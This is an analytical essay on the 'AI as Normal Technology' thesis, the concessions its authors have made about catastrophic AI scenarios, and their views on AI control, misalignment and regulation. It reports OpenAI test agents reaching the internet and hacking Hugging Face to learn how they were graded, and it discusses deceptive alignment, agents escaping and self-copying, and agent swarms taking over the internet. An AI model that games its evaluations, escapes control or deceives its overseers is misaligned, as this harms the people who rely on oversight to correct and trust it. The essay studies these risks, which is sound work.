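# Catastrophic AI scenarios that the authors of "AI as Normal Technology" place outside their thesis

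## What the normal-technology thesis claims and how far it is meant to reach

The normal-technology thesis holds that the benefits and harms of artificial intelligence (AI) arise mainly when people use it, that they unfold over decades, and that institutions can shape them. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor set it out in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay that they are now expanding into a book. "Normal" is an awkward word here, because they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which both changed most of ordinary life. In 2026 the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still feels pretty abnormal. Narayanan agreed that everyone should take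 the technology seriously. Earlier in the conversation, he had objected to the idea that it will transform the world in a year or two.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses the phrase "normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. It describes current AI as a tool and argues that thinking of it as a humanlike mind or a new species explains little about its effects on society. It predicts that this will remain true for the foreseeable future, even as AI becomes far more advanced. It also argues that people should keep AI under control as they do other tools, and that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

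Someone might accept one of these parts and doubt another, for example by agreeing that the AI of 2025 was a tool but doubting that its successors will be. The prescriptive part also makes the thesis harder to test, since a bad outcome could mean that the prediction was wrong or that nobody followed the advice.

### The chain from invention to diffusion

"AI as Normal Technology" draws on the theory of how innovations spread and separates four stages that people discussing AI tend to merge. Invention means developing new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and innovation means building products on those methods. Adoption is when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads and organisations, laws and habits adapt. In a set of slides with the same title, Narayanan gave each stage an example, a way to measure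 it and some factors that slow it. He split diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation.

| Stage | Example | Yardstick | What slows it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) | Researchers herding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps professionals | The gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably |
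| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Benchmarks belong only to the top row, and "AI as Normal Technology" attributes much of the excitement about AI to people reading them as if they belonged to the bottom row. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam. That is poor evidence about whether it can practise law, because answering exam questions is not a lawyer's job.

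The clearest example of a safety limit in "AI as Normal Technology" is a tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so it could rely on a judgement the doctor had already made. In hospitals, where a useful warning has to come before the prescription, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. The authors conclude that complex models hide errors of this kind, and that people who make high-stakes decisions are therefore slow to rely on them and will remain so. They also list about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk scores, most of which ran on simple statistical techniques that are decades old.

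I would put more weight on the list than on the sepsis tool.

The 2021 validation study that "AI as Normal Technology" cites describes the tool as "widely implemented", so hospitals had adopted it before the study exposed the failure.

Where errors do less harm, the authors expect weaker constraints on adoption, but they still expect it to be slow. An August 2024 study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet this use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. These figures are two years old, and they illustrate the difference between having a tool and relying on it better than they measure current use. The historical model is electrification, which barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which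 also meant changing how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Adoption also feeds back into innovation. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could teach itself chess in hours because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars needed a similar loop of practice and improvement, but it took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads.

The thesis does not require AI capabilities to stall. The authors accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they hold that economic effects would be gradual even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* said that readers who had warmed to the thesis after a disappointing model release may have misunderstood it, and that a breakthrough the next day should not make anyone more sceptical of it either. Record benchmark scores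 alone are therefore not evidence against the thesis, but rapid adoption in consequential tasks would be. The authors name the adoption rate as a key metric to track.

### Why the authors would meet harm at deployment

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that most of AI's harms, like its benefits, arise only when people deploy it, and that every step towards deployment gives a firm, a regulator or a user a chance to intervene. In the paper's account, humans might lose control of AI if growing capabilities first gave AI systems power, meaning the ability to change their environment, and those systems then acted against human interests.

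People who fear superintelligence, or AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every domain, tend to doubt that we can keep a highly capable system from gaining power. They put their hopes in alignment, which means changing an AI system itself so that it behaves as its developers and users intend. "AI as Normal Technology" considers alignment useful but brittle, and argues that people can deny even very capable systems the power to do catastrophic damage. The paper proposes doing this through AI control, which means placing safeguards around a system that should hold even if the system is misaligned. A developer can give an AI agent access only to the files it needs, monitor it for odd behaviour, make its actions reversible or install a circuit breaker that halts it at a set threshold. The paper treats having a human approve every action as an extreme version of control that usually turns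 into rubber-stamping.

"AI as Normal Technology" also calls superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. It argues that intelligence does not fall on a single scale, and that AI systems should be compared with people who have AI to help them. Chess is an exception because raw speed of calculation decides it. In 2025 the paper predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters because a system that could talk its overseers out of their precautions would weaken many forms of control at once.

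The Knight First Amendment Institute essay applies this reasoning to four kinds of potentially catastrophic risk: accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment. It also discusses a fifth group of harms, such as inequality and the decline of the free press, which the authors think are less likely to be existential but matter more if AI is normal. They think developers and deployers are mainly responsible for preventing accidents, with regulation where market pressure fails. In an arms race, competitors deploy AI with too little oversight because they fear falling behind. The authors see this as similar to earlier races to the bottom in meatpacking, mining and steamboats, which regulators ended by making companies bear the costs of poor safety. They are encouraged by self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead of the more aggressive Cruise, but not by social media, where harms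 were hard to trace to a product and regulators moved slowly.

On misuse, "AI as Normal Technology" argues that a model often lacks information about how its output will be used. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. The paper therefore proposes putting the main protection where attacks occur, through email filters, safer browsers and trained staff. For biological weapons, it proposes screening materials and equipment.

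Misalignment occurs when an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user, although nobody means harm. "AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the four, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. The paper gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot took the order literally, it might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with anything larger. This reasoning is sound for failures that show up in early tests, but weaker for a system that behaves well until it has power, a possibility known as deceptive alignment. The paper treats deception as an engineering problem to address with better detection and with defences outside the model.

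Less of this rests on slow diffusion than many readers assume. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan explained in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that now shares the essay's name, that slow diffusion supports their argument about jobs. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The slow adoption of electricity in factories is therefore no evidence about bioterrorism. On misalignment, they had relied on a separate claim, that control without alignment is possible and not particularly hard. They have since corrected parts of their view of safety.

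### A median outcome, without probabilities

"AI as Normal Technology" aims to describe "what we view as the median outcome" and attaches no probabilities to it. Strictly, a median is the point with as much probability on one side as on the other, so it doesn't show how likely the extremes are. A normal median would be compatible with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe or a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The paper leaves out probabilities deliberately. It argues that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar past events, such as car insurers have, or a precise model, such as poker players have, and that AI risk offers neither. That is a fair reason to distrust the estimates in circulation, but it leaves open the likelihood of the extreme outcomes that concern most people who worry about catastrophe.

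"AI as Normal Technology" also covers outcomes beyond the middle of the range. Its chapters on risk are about catastrophes, and when asked how prepared society is for them, Narayanan said, "We have work to do but we're on track." That claim about extreme outcomes needs its own support.

"AI as Normal Technology" sets two other explicit limits. It leaves out military AI because, in the authors' view, classified capabilities and different dynamics call for a separate analysis. It also describes a world with AI much more advanced than today's, but the authors say they do not know what comes after that, much as an observer at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have prepared for factories but not for computers. They give no date for this second limit, though they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

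That last forecast appears in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 joint statement with three of their main opponents. In it, both sides used "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that learns, adapts, acts alone and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they can, faster and cheaper. They also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones, which then do that research better.

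AI 2027, the rival account, is a scenario from April 2025. Its authors expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AI systems automate AI research. In the joint statement, they gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI.

How far apart the two camps are depends on which version of the thesis is meant. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reduces it to the claim that a long causal chain lies between capability and impact, with many points at which people can intervene, and calls this claim very weak. Someone could accept it and still expect disaster if they thought the chain would be short in the one case that mattered. *AI as Normal Technology* also makes much stronger claims, that change will take decades and that control needs no breakthrough. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, attacks these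 stronger claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The thesis's authors have named conditions, including strong AGI within a decade, under which it would fail or stop being useful. That leaves the question of whether the scenarios people fear most fall within the thesis or outside it.

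## What the authors concede, item by item

Narayanan and Kapoor have made their concessions over a year and a half. The earliest are caveats in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Others followed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that September and in the joint statement in Asterisk that November. On September 14, 2026, they published an essay of more than 13,000 words on AI safety in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. By then, hundreds of OpenAI agents had got onto the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find out how the test was grading them. A follow-up in the newsletter, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, contains one more concession.

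These statements affect the thesis in different ways. A condition of failure is an event that would make all or part of the thesis false or useless. A limit of scope is a subject on which the authors make no claim, so a disaster there would not refute them, but their optimism is no reason to think one unlikely. An admission of uncertainty lowers confidence in the thesis without identifying what would refute it. A correction of an error concerns something the authors accept they got wrong.

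| Date | Source | Subject | The authors' words | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Knight First Amendment Institute | The world after advanced AI | "What comes after it? We do not know." | Limit of scope |
| April 2025 | Knight First Amendment Institute | Military AI | "We explicitly exclude military AI from our analysis" | Limit of scope |
| April 2025 | Knight First Amendment Institute | Preventing accidents | "this optimistic assessment might not hold" | Condition of failure |
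| April 2025 | Knight First Amendment Institute | Spreading AI through open-source models | "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence" | Admission of uncertainty |
| September 2025 | *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* | The size of any error | "wrong wholesale" | Admission of uncertainty |
| September 2025 | *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* | Self-improvement | "our whole thesis might be wrong" | Admission of uncertainty |
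| November 2025 | Asterisk | Strong AGI within a decade | "has failed and/or is no longer useful" | Condition of failure |
| September 2026 | AI as Normal Technology | Controlling more capable agents | "if we invest adequately" | Condition of failure |
| September 2026 | AI as Normal Technology | Risks before deployment | "did not pay sufficient attention" | Correction of an error |
| September 2026 | AI as Normal Technology | Company precautions | "too confident" | Correction of an error |
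| September 2026 | AI as Normal Technology | Uneven capability | "underplayed the importance of jaggedness" | Correction of an error |
| After September 14, 2026 | AI as Normal Technology | AI agents taking over the internet | "not obviously outside the realm of possibility" | Admission of uncertainty |

### Strong AGI within a decade

The authors and their opponents agree on the broadest condition under which the thesis would fail. In Asterisk, both camps agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if somebody developed and deployed it in the near future. They reason that when a machine takes over one task, the people who did it can usually move to another, and whatever the machine still cannot do sets the pace of the whole process. Strong AGI would by definition learn and adapt at least as well as top humans. It would therefore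 also be better than people at moving to the next task, so human work would no longer slow change.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI arrives within a decade, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". It would have failed if its predictions about the pace of change turned out false. It could also be right that harm comes through a chain from capability to deployment, but no longer be useful because the chain had become too short for any legislature or regulator to act on. They do not choose between these outcomes.

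The decade from November 2025 to late 2035 covers the median dates of all three AI 2027 authors. This is roughly what they expect to happen, while Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a remote possibility.

An AI system that matched the best humans at research or hacking, but could not also do nearly everything else, would not meet the condition. In a footnote that Narayanan and Kapoor did not sign, the AI 2027 authors say they expect AI to stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if there is a long gap between AI that matches top humans in most jobs and AI that matches them in almost all.

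The condition also requires deployment. A company might build strong AGI and use it only for its own research, and the agreed wording leaves unclear whether the thesis would then have failed. Elsewhere in the statement, both camps agree that rapid, secret gains in capability would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, because secrecy would hinder oversight. The authors therefore accept that a catastrophe could begin inside a company, but they expect bottlenecks such as a lack of real-world data to prevent gains that rapid.

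#### The gradual route

The authors qualify their concession about strong AGI by saying that it might arrive slowly. They say in Asterisk that generality is a joint property of an AI system and its environment, and that nobody will produce strong AGI in a laboratory by making language models larger. Developers would need to repeatedly put a system to work in the real world, learn from its mistakes, improve it and then trust it with something harder.

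According to "AI as Normal Technology", several things slow this loop down. Mistakes in consequential work are expensive or deadly, as the long development of self-driving cars showed. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so an AI system cannot pick it up by reading. Firms and individuals are reluctant to hand over sensitive data, and in fields such as health care the law may forbid it. Developers might therefore have to repeat the process in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation. Gaining new knowledge may also require experiments on people, from drug trials to changes in economic policy. The authors doubt that societies would let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly, and think societies should not.

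The authors say their framework could remain helpful if strong AGI came by this route. Strong AGI arriving soon would refute them, but its arrival in 2060, after decades of trial and error, would not refute the thesis on this count. That is fair, since the thesis was always largely about pace. But this defence depends on the claim that feedback is slow, which is convincing for medicine and for running a large organisation. It is less convincing for work that a computer can check by itself, such as much of programming, where a system can practise thousands of times at little risk.

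### Accidents that ordinary incentives would not prevent

The authors rely on companies, market pressure and regulation to prevent accidents. Seven months before the joint statement, their Knight First Amendment Institute essay listed three narrower conditions under which this could fail.

One scenario that "AI as Normal Technology" places outside its thesis is an arms race in which the rewards of AI are so great that competitors keep cutting corners despite the usual pressures. Another is an accident that puts a company out of business, when the company is so large that no one could learn from its collapse because it "might take down civilization with it". The paper's example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. The last is an inconspicuous company losing control of an agent, which escapes and copies itself.

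The authors would deal with arms races through industry-by-industry regulation. They regard the concentration of power in one company as a bigger problem than the accident that company might cause, and they want policy to prevent it. They treat an escaped agent as a case of misalignment, which they call a speculative risk.

"AI as Normal Technology" also mentions that AI might spread through consequential work too quickly for regulators to intervene in time, though its authors had seen no example of this as of April 2025.

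Any of these events would undermine the authors' account of accidents but not other parts of the thesis. For example, a runaway agent at a small company would be little evidence about how fast offices adopt AI. Strong AGI within a decade, however, would refute the whole thesis.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* called AI control without alignment not particularly hard. A year later, in September 2026, the authors wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that control is not a solved problem and that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest adequately in it. They called for research into better methods, tools that put known methods into practice, and changes in how AI companies run themselves.

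The statements are compatible if existing methods are good enough for existing agents, and the authors believe known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But a reader of the 2025 guide could have concluded that control would require little deliberate effort. In the newer essay, control depends on how much companies and governments spend and on whether the research succeeds.

### What comes after advanced AI

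The authors decline to forecast anything beyond the world that the Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes, in which a growing share of human work consists of controlling advanced AI. People in that world monitor AI systems and specify exactly what they want from them, much as factory workers went from manual labour to supervising machines. They think looking further ahead would be as futile as trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Once the world they describe arrives, they say, people will be better able to see what comes next.

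In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the authors report that the AI 2027 group asks them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045 and considers their lack of a concrete scenario a deficiency. They reply that writing such scenarios makes sense only within the AI 2027 worldview. They also say that parts of their framework may eventually need revision, but only beyond the point that anyone can now prepare for.

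This is a reasonable limit for a forecast. Nobody would blame an early industrialist for failing to foresee the computer. But the authors see no need to look further ahead because they reject "fast takeoff", a rapid jump from roughly human-level AI to something far more powerful, so the limit depends on that prediction. In the Industrial Revolution, generations passed between the first factories and the first computers, which gave people time to assess what had changed. If AI capabilities jumped, the world the authors describe might last only a few years or never become established, and people would lose the chance to plan the next step.

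The joint statement in Asterisk puts the endpoint of the gradual route to strong AGI beyond the same horizon. So the thesis fails if strong AGI comes soon, and the authors make no forecast about strong AGI that comes late. They don't describe how people would live safely alongside it in either case. The thesis therefore offers little reassurance to someone whose main fear is strong AGI itself, rather than its early arrival.

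### Military AI

"AI as Normal Technology" defines an arms race to include militaries as well as companies and policymakers in different countries, but it explicitly excludes military AI from the argument that follows.

"AI as Normal Technology" again excludes military AI when it discusses nuclear technology, though the authors agree that military AI is "an area of concern". People often compare AI to nuclear weapons, over which countries did race, but the authors think nuclear power is the better comparison for accidents with civilian AI. Countries did not race to build reactors carelessly, because an accident would mostly harm the country that allowed it, and fear of accidents led to a public backlash in many places.

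The reactor argument could not cover weapons, because it relies on the government that accepts a danger also suffering from it, and a weapon is meant to harm someone else. "AI as Normal Technology" also concedes that governments in a great-power conflict could accept the harm from unsafe civilian AI at home so that their own industry wins. In April 2025, its authors saw no sign of this in how countries were adopting AI, as opposed to how those countries talked about developing it.

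By September 2026, the authors had listed military AI as a danger. "AI as Normal Technology" names it alongside biological risk as something society should build defences against. That does not by itself extend their reasoning about arms races to armies. If an AI catastrophe began in a war, the authors could fairly say that their thesis had never covered it. The exclusion does not change how likely such a catastrophe is, so anyone estimating the total danger needs another source for this part.

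### How wrong they might be

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the authors say only that they cannot be certain of their predictions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* is more specific, in a parenthesis about why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and AI 2027. They argue that each is a coherent worldview with its own account of how technology affects society, and that anyone who mixes the two may end up contradicting themselves. They conclude that, if they are wrong, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong".

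The remark addresses how large the error could be without estimating how likely it is. It still affects how to read their median forecast. A government could follow the authors' advice and make small adjustments if the main alternative to that forecast were offices adopting AI somewhat faster than expected, but small adjustments would not be enough if the main alternative resembles AI 2027.

The same guide also gives a reason to doubt the remark. The authors accept there that someone could coherently agree with their arguments about the economy but not with those about safety. They could therefore be right about jobs and wrong about control, rather than wrong wholesale. The corrections of September 2026 are also partial, since the authors revised some of their views on safety but kept the framework.

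"Wholesale" may refer only to that framework, which the guide calls the core of the thesis. But the guide also says that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, and the authors have since conceded that they neglected development risks, so even a partial correction can affect the core.

#### What an error would cost

The authors recognise that their advice could do harm if they are wrong. They favour resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from harms it cannot predict. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they sort resilience measures into four groups and argue that three of them would help whatever AI turns out to be. Measures in these three groups include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government and building early warning systems. The fourth group promotes competition and makes powerful AI widely available,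 partly by releasing open models that anyone can download. The authors accept that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and write that fostering open-source AI would "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence".

They still recommend pursuing these measures cautiously while governments get better at changing course, because the opposite policy also carries risks. Restricting powerful AI to a handful of companies would concentrate power, and a flaw in one widely used model could expose everyone who relied on it. If AI is a normal technology, they argue, such drastic restrictions would make things much worse.

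Changing course is harder with open models than with most policies, because a government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. This part of the advice therefore depends more on the thesis being right than, say, the advice to hire more experts does.

#### Institutions that do not prepare

The latest concession concerns the institutions the thesis relies on. In AI as Normal Technology, the authors agree with many people in AI safety that governments drastically underinvest in protecting society from catastrophic risks. Their main example is pandemics. In 2019, before COVID-19, a report from a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person per year. At least 11 high-level panels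 and commissions have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, but most of these never became policy.

The authors think cybersecurity is worse off. The field has no tradition of modelling catastrophes, and Lloyd's, the London insurance market, does not cover severe state-backed cyberattacks. Five years ago, Narayanan was already telling his Princeton students that cascading failures could take down essentially the whole internet for an extended period. The authors therefore do not dismiss a claim by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. They find his wording somewhat hyperbolic, but call the scenario "not obviously outside the realm of possibility" and want researchers to study it.

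This concession weakens the case for optimism more than the claim about the internet does. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that change will be slow enough for institutions to respond, but institutions did little about pandemics despite years of warning and a cheap remedy. Their inaction is also hard to reconcile with Narayanan's remark to Mounk that society has work to do but is on track. The authors would answer that the failure is not specific to AI, which in their view amplifies existing risks. That is true, but a weakness that predates AI can still expose society to new dangers.

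### Concessions that need closer examination

Four other concessions go to the heart of the dispute over catastrophe:

- On self-improvement, the authors wrote in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it, and in September 2026 Narayanan added that "full" self-improvement is where the balance of human agency over AI can break.
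- On risks before deployment, they accept in AI as Normal Technology that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and evaluate models.
- On company precautions, they say that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic steps to control their systems.
- On uneven capability, or "jaggedness", they say that they gave too little weight to AI being much better at some tasks than others, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

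### What they have not conceded

Some of what the authors accepted in the joint statement in Asterisk is consistent with their thesis, though it can look like a retreat. They agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that tests miss. This is one reason they rely on AI control. They also expect that, in the long run, AI could automate most cognitive tasks, as machines took over most physical ones, while people still control AI systems and decide how to use them.

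In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the authors call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they point out that modern humans have vastly more power than their distant ancestors, despite few biological differences, because they have better knowledge and tools, and the authors count AI among those tools.

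This is consistent with saying that the thesis would fail if strong AGI were built. The definition of strong AGI compares AI with what top humans can do, and doesn't require a scale of intelligence that extends far beyond them. The thesis could therefore fail even if nobody builds a superintelligence.

Strong AGI would still make the authors' comparison between AI and people who use it harder to defend. They admit that in chess, a person paired with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. If an AI system could do almost everything people can, faster and more cheaply, a human partner might have as little to add in most other work.

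The authors also do not accept that a rogue agent, one that acts outside its operators' control, is inherently catastrophic. In AI as Normal Technology, they attribute that belief to an assumption in the AI safety community that such agents would bring an endless list of risks. They would rather identify particular risks and build defences against each. They consider cyberattacks urgent because agents can carry them out from start to finish without human help. An escaped agent would still need some means of doing great damage, and society could try to block each one.

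In their 2025 essay, they accepted that an escaped agent might cause a catastrophe, but they deny that it must. The disagreement is over whether people can identify the routes to catastrophe in advance. If a capable agent could find one that nobody had thought of, defences against known risks would not stop it, and society would have to limit the damage and recover.

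## Why the authors think the thesis survives its concessions

Narayanan and Kapoor still defend the thesis while making these concessions. They see it as a claim about causes, which can be true even if there are known conditions under which it would fail. They also think governments can choose good policies now, before the disagreement about AI is settled.

### A claim about causes

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the authors say that the core of their thesis is its account of how AI and society affect each other, not any specific effect they predict. On this reading, when they concede a scenario, they describe conditions under which their account would stop applying, without predicting that those conditions will occur.

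In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity. He then explained why he is "not losing sleep" over recursive self-improvement. The authors think many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, and O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying self-improvement would follow the usual patterns of diffusion.

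Narayanan's best evidence comes from software engineering, where AI is furthest along. In his July 2026 conversation with Mounk in Persuasion, he said that AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides most cognitive work into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result, which includes checking it and answering for it. AI has shrunk the doing, and the other two parts have grown to fill the time. Mounk asked whether this only reflected the current stage of the technology, since companies built around AI might need much less human judgement.

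The example supports the claim that capability alone does not transform a profession. It is weak evidence about when the thesis would fail, because strong AGI would by definition be able to do the deciding and delivering as well. Naming a condition has no bearing on how likely it is. The authors argue separately that strong AGI is remote because developers can build it only through slow practice in the real world.

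The authors also accept in the guide that human and political choices could make radically different futures possible, including the one in AI 2027. This is why they call the thesis a prescription as much as a prediction.

### Policy that does not wait for the theory

Narayanan told Mounk that existential threats are "valid things to worry about" and that he is glad people study them. He objects to planning as if the transformation will take only a year or two. On that assumption, retraining workers would be pointless and governments could prepare only for mass joblessness. He thinks ordinary policymaking can work but has to get faster than it was with social media, where researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to catch up.

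The authors' main proposal is resilience. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they borrow a list of four ways to govern a new technology from Marchant and Stevens. Risk analysis and precaution both require a government to identify dangers before deployment, which the authors think is too difficult with AI. Liability makes companies pay for harm afterwards, but it can be hard to prove what caused the harm, and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful work. The fourth, resilience, would make an attack less likely if someone stole a powerful model, for example, and would help society recover faster if one came.

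The authors also want governments to treat better evidence as a goal in its own right. They think research could help settle the risk of catastrophic misalignment, much as further measurements settled the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers had given YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. So the authors want governments to fund studies of how criminals actually use AI, require companies to report harmful incidents, and protect outside researchers from legal threats.

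"AI as Normal Technology" judges policies by robustness, meaning that a policy should help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind it are wrong. Incident reporting easily meets this standard. Promoting open models fails it if superintelligence is possible, and restricting access fails it if AI is normal, so robustness is not a basis for choosing between them.

The authors argue that it is illegitimate for a liberal state to restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants restrictions. In the authors' experience, many opponents of California's AI safety bill in 2024 felt that the government was exceeding its authority. But people who fear catastrophe could similarly complain that open releases of AI models would expose them to a danger because other people believe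 it is remote.

### The case against restricting access

Nonproliferation policies limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. They include export controls on chips, licences to build models and bans on open models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the authors argue that such policies would be very hard to enforce. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and governments and rich companies can easily afford to build them. As training gets cheaper, monitoring the data centres where it happens also becomes less practical.

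The authors worry about a flaw in one widely used model. There is a precedent in the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Restricting access to models would also mean that only researchers at a few companies had the deep access that safety research needs.

The authors add that a centralised approach could produce the dangerous systems it aims to prevent. A developer that trusted its chatbot more than its users might let the chatbot read their search histories to judge whether a request was malicious. The chatbot would then have more data and more discretion, and the authors think this kind of power is what makes AI dangerous.

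They developed the argument in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought that AI's unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary regulation.

The authors say that three features make an intervention more extraordinary:

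- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. The authors do not reject every restriction. They call export controls on chips modest and think voluntary tests before release could give defenders time to prepare.

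The authors doubt that restrictions can achieve much more than that. Nuclear nonproliferation required treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to go on adding controls, perhaps eventually on the movement of researchers. The authors therefore ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop.

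The authors' main precedent is encryption. The American government once restricted its export, proposed a way for officials to read private messages and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The authors also give a counterexample, in which terrorists' use of dynamite led the FBI to expand its surveillance and the public accepted it.

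The example of encryption is a good warning against panic, but it is less helpful where a single misuse could kill a great many people, because a government that had been too permissive could not correct its mistake afterwards.

The May essay also explains why governments neglect resilience. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals, power companies and many others to act together, and American government is bad at this. Restricting AI companies is easier because the president can do much of it alone, and it feels fair because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. The authors would rather repair ordinary policymaking. They warn that governments that don't will end up taking extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective. Their preferred alternative to restrictions therefore does not yet exist on the scale they think necessary.

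In September 2026, they also argued in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that standards for how these companies run themselves should be a key way to "pace the frontier". Such standards could affect work inside a company before it releases anything, without limiting who may own a powerful model.

### Why the authors distrust probabilities of extinction

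In September 2026, many people learned for the first time that AI researchers estimate the probability of human extinction, which people in the field call "p(doom)". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how an online panic over estimates of 10%, 20% or more followed a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon.

Narayanan and Kapoor had argued two years earlier, in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments should not act on these probabilities. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, but they argue that a government that bans open models because of an estimate must be able to justify the estimate to the people the ban harms.

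One way to justify an estimate of risk is with a record of similar events. Car insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past accidents they count, but that is accurate enough for setting prices. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have looked at animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but the authors reply that none of these helps to show whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

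Scientists can estimate a risk without past cases if they have a reliable model. They can do this for huge asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how impacts become rarer as size increases. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting, spent months trying to persuade each other. The experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave 1% or more.

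#### Why a track record does not help

The authors use a thought experiment to question whether we should trust forecasters because they have been right about other things. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. We can call this floor ε and suppose that the true probabilities are evenly distributed between 0 and 1.

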